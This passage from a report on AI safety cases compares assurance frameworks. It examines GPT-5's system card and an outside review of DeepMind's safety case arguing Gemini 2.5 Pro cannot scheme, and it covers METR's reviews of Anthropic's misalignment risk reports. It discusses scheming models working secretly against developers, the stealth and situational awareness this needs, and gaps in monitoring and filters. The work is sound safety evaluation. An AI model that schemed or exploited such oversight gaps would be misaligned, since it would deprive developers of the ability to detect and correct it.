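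Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a frontier safety case into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another. Their objection also applies to BIG's modules if teams review each one in isolation. A diagram linking the modules helps only if somebody reviews the whole safety case.

### The cost of keeping it up to date

Habli and colleagues say that a safety case should change with new evidence, but they concentrate on its structure and do not estimate the work involved, which could be considerable. SMIRK needed 34 items for AMLAS alone, even though it ran only in a simulator. SACE adds 31 activities, and the ethical argument requires further work. Habli and colleagues expect more detail for systems that are more critical, new or uncertain, so a simple product would need less.

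Changes also spread between modules. If a hospital's sepsis model is retrained to avoid sudden dose changes, engineers have to repeat the tests for its other hazards, and somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is still acceptable. The provider of a general-purpose model could write one argument for all its customers. That would save work at first, but an update could mean every customer has to recheck its own system argument.

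The templates also change. The July 2026 edition of SACE revised the documents and argument pattern for verification, so teams that used the 2022 edition have to decide whether to revise their safety cases.

People have more experience with SACE than with the whole BIG structure. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) discusses the use of SACE on a robotic glovebox for handling nuclear material. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* reports that organisations and regulators in several fields use or recommend AMLAS and SACE, though the centre is promoting its own methods.

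### Building a safety case from standard parts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and stable designs, but that developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. A supplier may also change the model in ways the system owner cannot control.

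They divide safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence, and list common types of each, which can overlap. A claim might be that a model lacks a certain capability or stays within a limit. An argument might compare the system with an existing one or explain the cause of its behaviour. Evidence might come from experiments, experts or use in the field. Four reusable patterns cover recurring problems, such as evaluating a system when nobody knows the right answers.

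| | Habli and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main help for the author | A map of how ethical, system and model arguments support one another | A catalogue of parts and patterns for building an argument |
| Model updates | Call for monitoring and revision | Provide a pattern for updates and keep versions of the safety case |
| Organisations | Treat them mainly as context and through transparency | Propose tools for the developer, the assessor and the oversight body |
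| Application | Examples from several systems | A case study of a government system that evaluates tenders |

Of the three tools, the builder updates the safety case after each test, the validator lets assessors check it, and the registry stores approved versions. These tools give organisations clearer jobs than BIG does and would make missing or outdated evidence easier to find. BIG is more helpful for deciding which arguments a safety case needs. A team could use BIG for the overall structure and Lee and colleagues' patterns inside each module.

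Their patterns could help in the sepsis example, because a comparative argument has to name what the system is being compared with. The results support the claim that the retrained model makes fewer sudden dose changes than the original, but contradict the claim that it is no worse than clinicians. The hospital would have to decide which claim it needs before anyone could say whether the model had passed.

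## Frontier models, with safety claims traced by outside reviewers

The most capable general-purpose models have thousands of uses, whereas a sepsis model is built for one disease. The companies that build these general-purpose models publish long safety documents but seldom list the requirements that their evidence is supposed to support. Outside reviewers have tried to trace the safety claims in documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

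### Working backwards from the GPT-5 system card

In August 2025, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model, the product around it and the company's safety tests. It has about 60 pages, compared with one for the GPT-3 card in 2020. The GPT-5 card contains many statements about safety but no list of requirements. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the statements to the requirements that would explain them.

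Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, first collected the card's claims. They counted as a claim any statement that the model or system can or cannot do something, or that OpenAI has reduced a threat. A third expert, who specialises in requirements and safety-critical systems, met with them for about ten hours over three weeks to settle differences. The annotators then wrote down the requirement that each claim seemed to address, and the third expert helped them merge similar requirements and define unclear words.

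Definitions affected which links the team made. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A biased answer does not necessarily do that, so the team did not link OpenAI's bias test to the requirement on deception.

They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements, and many of the claims support several requirements at once. Khuu and colleagues did not sort the requirements by level, but these seven fit the three levels fairly well:

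| Level | Inferred requirement on GPT-5 | Claims that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Have little or no chemical or biological capability, and no more than previous models | 29 |
| Model | Deceive users less often than previous models | 8 |
| Model | Learn from data that passed a quality check | 3 |
| Model | Be fair | 1 |
| System | Have proper safeguards in the model and around it | 14 |
| Organisation | Monitor GPT-5 continuously | 3 |
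| Organisation | Continue research on users' emotional dependency and distress | 3 |

The 29 claims about chemical and biological capability make up 39% of the total, and 23 of them support no other requirement. This emphasis may be sensible, because a biological weapon could do far more harm than a biased answer. The count also measures how much OpenAI wrote, and one good experiment can provide more evidence than 20 statements. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-5 and is responsible for the whole system under the EU AI Act would find only one claim about fairness.

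### Requirements without a pass mark

Several of the inferred requirements have no measurable criterion. For example, any amount of research would satisfy the requirement on emotional dependency, and Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that directly supports it. This requirement describes what OpenAI intends to do, so it could work at the organisation level if it named a team, a deadline and a decision that depends on the findings.

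Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. Engineers can measure these differences, but a comparison does not set an acceptable level. If the previous model deceived users in 10% of tests, a new model that deceives them in 9% meets the requirement. The AI Clinician's developers had a similar problem when they compared its unsafe decisions with those of doctors.

Khuu and colleagues drew the argument for fairness as a justification diagram, a simpler relative of Goal Structuring Notation. From top to bottom it has three boxes:

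1. Conclusion: GPT-5 is fair.
2. Strategy: benchmark the model's biases.
3. Evidence: the result on BBQ, a set of test questions about social biases.

The evidence supports the strategy, and the strategy supports the conclusion, so every trace link is in place, but the satisfaction argument is mostly missing. OpenAI gives the raw BBQ results without defining fairness, naming the groups or situations it covers, or stating what score would be good enough. OpenAI also assumes, without stating it, that a model that does well on BBQ treats people fairly in use. Khuu and colleagues cite work on a Korean version of the benchmark, whose developers found they had to add questions about biases specific to Korea.

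### Capability and safeguards under one requirement

The requirements on chemical and biological capability, cyberattacks and self-improvement come from a document separate from the card, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. An auditor tracing a test result back to its source therefore has to consult both documents. Khuu and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to work out what the safety limits are, and that the card's loose structure makes it harder to check whether OpenAI followed the framework.

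They drew a second, much larger diagram for the chemical and biological requirement, with a branch for each kind of weapon. Both branches rely on safeguards, but the biological branch also relies on three strategies for assessing how much the system could help someone make a weapon, while the chemical branch adds only a single threshold assessment. OpenAI discusses both in one section of the card, so a reader could easily miss the difference.

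Half of the evidence in this diagram is about safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. These can stop people from using a dangerous capability, but they do not remove it from the model. This evidence is therefore irrelevant if the requirement at the top is that GPT-5 has little or no such capability. More probably, OpenAI meant that the whole system should not give dangerous help, and the reconstruction turned this into a requirement on the model.

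At least one link in the diagram also looks weak. The strategy of evaluating how much GPT-5 helps expert users rests on the evidence that OpenAI has a specific model for trusted experts, but the existence of that model does not show how much help it gives.

The diagrams are still useful for finding what a change would affect. Seven claims each support the same eight requirements, which include resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), protection of private data and the safeguards themselves. Counting the related requirements on weapons and cyberattacks, a change to one claim could affect up to ten of the 22 requirements. Using the same evidence for many requirements saves work, but one flawed test could weaken many conclusions.

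### What a single card can support

Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to this card, although an earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave similar impressions. They suggest interviewing the people who write the cards about whether they agree with the inferred requirements. Without those interviews, outside reviewers cannot tell whether OpenAI never wrote a missing requirement or wrote it and did not publish it.

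Working backwards from the card's claims also favours the hazards OpenAI chose to discuss. If the company had ignored a hazard completely, the card would contain no claim about it and the annotators would have inferred no requirement. To find such a gap, they would have to start from a list of hazards and trace forwards. Their classification of the requirements by type of risk helps a little, since it shows, for example, that only one of the 22 concerns misinformation.

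The reconstruction can go badly wrong, as it did with the self-improvement requirement. Khuu and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", which is an odd safety requirement because the framework tracks self-improvement as a source of risk.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave reviewers an explicit argument to examine. In May 2025 its researchers published a safety case about scheming, a model's secret work against its developers. The case has two main premises:

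- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to DeepMind's tests.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

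*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers from outside the company examined the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before.

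They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging assurance cases that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers therefore search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, a test may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The developer must then answer each defeater, or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

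The review had several steps:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted doubts, so that the first opinion voiced would not sway the others.
2. The team checked the scope, the definitions and the logic of every step, and marked defeaters on the diagram.
3. They modelled the system and the ways in which it could cause harm.
4. They weighed the evidence and looked for counter-examples.
5. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

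Many of the problems were apparent on the first reading. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers in closer contact with a developer could send a case back at that point and ask for the missing information before continuing.

### Where the links were missing

Most of these problems concern what the safety case is about, and so they come before any question about the test scores.

| Subject | In DeepMind's published case | What the reviewers needed |
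|---|---|---|
| The system | "AI model X" | Whether this includes tools, memory, surrounding software and safeguards |
| The setting | "Internal deployment" | Which staff use the model, for what tasks, with what permissions and oversight |
| The harm | "Severe harm", without a threshold | The scale of harm that the case covers |
| Hazards | Three threat models in prose | A structured analysis, with a reason to think it complete |
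| Requirements | Detailed descriptions of the tests | Requirements derived from the hazards, each linked to a test and a confidence level |
| Expiry | Immediate successors within four months | Measurable conditions that would end the case's validity |

Barrett and colleagues drew their own model of the system to see what the first gap hid. It has 11 components in four layers. People assign and review the work, software assembles the instructions and stores memory, the language model produces answers, and other software controls tools, permissions and monitoring. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11 components, the language model.

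The wildfire detector's developers also tested their network separately from the radio link and the fire service, but they had a list of system requirements that showed which part the network was responsible for. DeepMind's claim is about what a model could do in deployment. Instructions, stored memory and search results can give a model information about its surroundings, so tests of the language model alone may underestimate how much information the deployed system has.

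The meaning of "internal deployment" matters just as much. It could mean a few research teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Maps. Engineers usually demand stronger evidence when more people are exposed to a hazard and operators have less chance of stopping it. Barrett and colleagues could not establish how many people would be exposed or how much chance operators would have of stopping a hazard, so they had to guess how rigorous the case should be and concluded that the demands should be high.

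DeepMind identified sabotage of code, research and decisions as ways harm could arise, which Barrett and colleagues call a useful start. However, it published no hazard log with causes, consequences and severity, no target for reducing the risk and no list of derived requirements. In the lane-centring study, readers could find mistakes in the calculations because the steps from hazard to model were written down. In what DeepMind published, they can see the tests and the safety claim, but few of the steps that connect them.

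### Testing the first premise

The case depends on the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind supported this premise partly by comparing the model to employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal analysis behind the comparison and regard it as an intuitive analogy.

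They offer as counter-examples two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

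CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram covers severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording deliberately. A defender could still reply that both accidents are outside the case's intended subject, because neither involved scheming and the text, unlike the diagram, limits the case to scheming.

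Barrett and colleagues also asked how far the test results support the second premise. They compared how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer begins 80% sure that a model lacks an ability. A model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, but the tests are narrow, so a model with it would still fail half the time. If the model fails, the reviewer should then be only about 88% sure. Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these because they considered the estimates too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment.

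One of the counter-cases concerns the organisation. DeepMind's case contains no argument about how the company controls changes, supervises the model's users or responds to incidents. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies have to justify such processes as well as test the product. The Tempe crash showed what can happen when a company relies on human oversight without checking how well it works.

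### Four months of validity

DeepMind's researchers expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. A fixed period suits a model less well than a component that wears out at a known rate, because a single training run can produce a large improvement at any time.

DeepMind also has commercial reasons to improve the capabilities that would invalidate its safety case. A model that understands its situation is a better assistant, and some of the skills that stealth depends on, such as planning and creativity, are useful in ordinary work. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to specify what would invalidate it, including a new version, a jump in test scores, new tools or a wider group of users. Change impact analysis could then begin when one of these changes occurs instead of waiting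 for the next scheduled review.

Their own review appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case. By then the four months had passed, so its findings could improve later cases but not affect the decision to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four person-months is a modest effort for safety engineering, but it may still be slow for a company that releases several models a year.

### Credit and doubt on both sides

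Barrett and colleagues praised the argument's clear structure, the thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's decision to make the tests public. They found the case unusually explicit about its reliance on those tests and about some of its weaknesses. They regarded the gaps as typical of the field.

A member of DeepMind's team explained the intended meaning of the top claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review does not include a reply.

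How serious the faults found by the review are depends on what the safety case was for. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had informed a deployment decision or was a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, the missing hazard logs are a much smaller fault, and DeepMind may have records that it did not publish. The review is also not an independent test of Assurance 2.0, because one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0 took part.

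### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its safety claims in periodic risk reports. One published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

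METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

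So METR accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. A reader who checked only whether the reviewers agreed would miss this. It matters because some parts of the argument will stay valid longer than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight main claims, and the table shows how a new model would affect some of them.

| Anthropic's claim | What it depends on | When a new model arrives |
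|---|---|---|
| 1: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability | Somebody has to establish it again |
| 3.1: experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely | Track record | It carries over only as far as the new model resembles the old ones |
| 3.3: the training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment | Training methods | It carries over only if the training is similar |
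| 3.4: the alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely | Tests of the model | Somebody has to repeat the tests |
| 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment | Safeguards | It carries over only if the safeguards also work on a more capable model |

Claim 6 is worded modestly. Even if "somewhat likely" meant 75%, the safeguards would still leave a quarter of that part of the risk.

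### A safety case that depends on limited capability

A simple calculation shows why this matters for the next model. Suppose that catastrophic harm requires a model to be seriously misaligned, to be capable of causing the harm and to get past the safeguards. If the three are independent, then

risk = chance of misalignment × chance of sufficient capability × chance that safeguards fail

With invented figures of 5%, 0.1% and 50%, the risk is 1 in 40,000. If the company trains the next model in the same way and keeps the same safeguards, but the chance of sufficient capability rises from 0.1% to 50%, the risk becomes 1 in 80, which is 500 times as high.

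Anthropic argued in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a scope can work if it includes a capability limit and the company can tell when a model crosses it.

The second condition is getting harder to meet. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it needed more hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. The tasks measured software and research skills, not the covert capabilities in Anthropic's first claim, but a test that a model nearly always passes cannot establish a limit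 on any ability. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the skills used in AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Timing adds to the difficulty. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The review of Anthropic's misalignment argument came out seven weeks later, and 97 days after the period the risk report covered. Anyone who wanted to apply the review to Mythos 5.1 first had to establish that the claim about limited capability was still true.

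A reviewer can test whether a safety case will last by removing the capability claim and checking whether the remaining claims still support the conclusion. METR's reasoning suggests that Anthropic's case would fail this test. Companies therefore need strong evidence for the safeguards themselves before capabilities reach the limit. A company that waits until then will have a more capable model and no valid safety case for it.

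The same risk report, in a different section from the one on misalignment, disclosed a gap in the filters that are meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For about eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on chats with contractors, of which there were 133 million, according to The Next Web. A trace link from the hazard to the filters would have looked complete throughout, and only a check of where the filters were running could have found the gap.

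METR (2026) also considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public release. A periodic review can include models that the company uses internally and never sells. The August risk report covered such a model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. However, reviews at fixed intervals also need a rule for what happens when a much more capable model appears between reviews.

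### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which included material left out of the public version. Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who traced the monitoring claim to its evidence in the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, even though the evidence was real and did relate to the claim.

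Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after feedback and changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its next assessment, though readers saw less of the evidence.

| | October review of the misalignment argument | November assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
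|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| What readers can trace | METR's reasoning, but not all the examples behind it | METR's main conclusions and a description of the missing evidence |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the November redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

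Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar approach for confidential material, in which developers state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Readers can then see that a claim is linked to evidence and who examined it, but they have to rely on the reviewers' judgement about whether the evidence supports the claim.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough. She argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. SMIRK's loosened limit supports her point about openness, because in a confidential report it would have been found only if one reviewer had compared two numbers.

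Different versions of one claim can also leave readers with different impressions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was probably too high but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

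The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. This omission matters because small differences are most important near a limit that triggers further action. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
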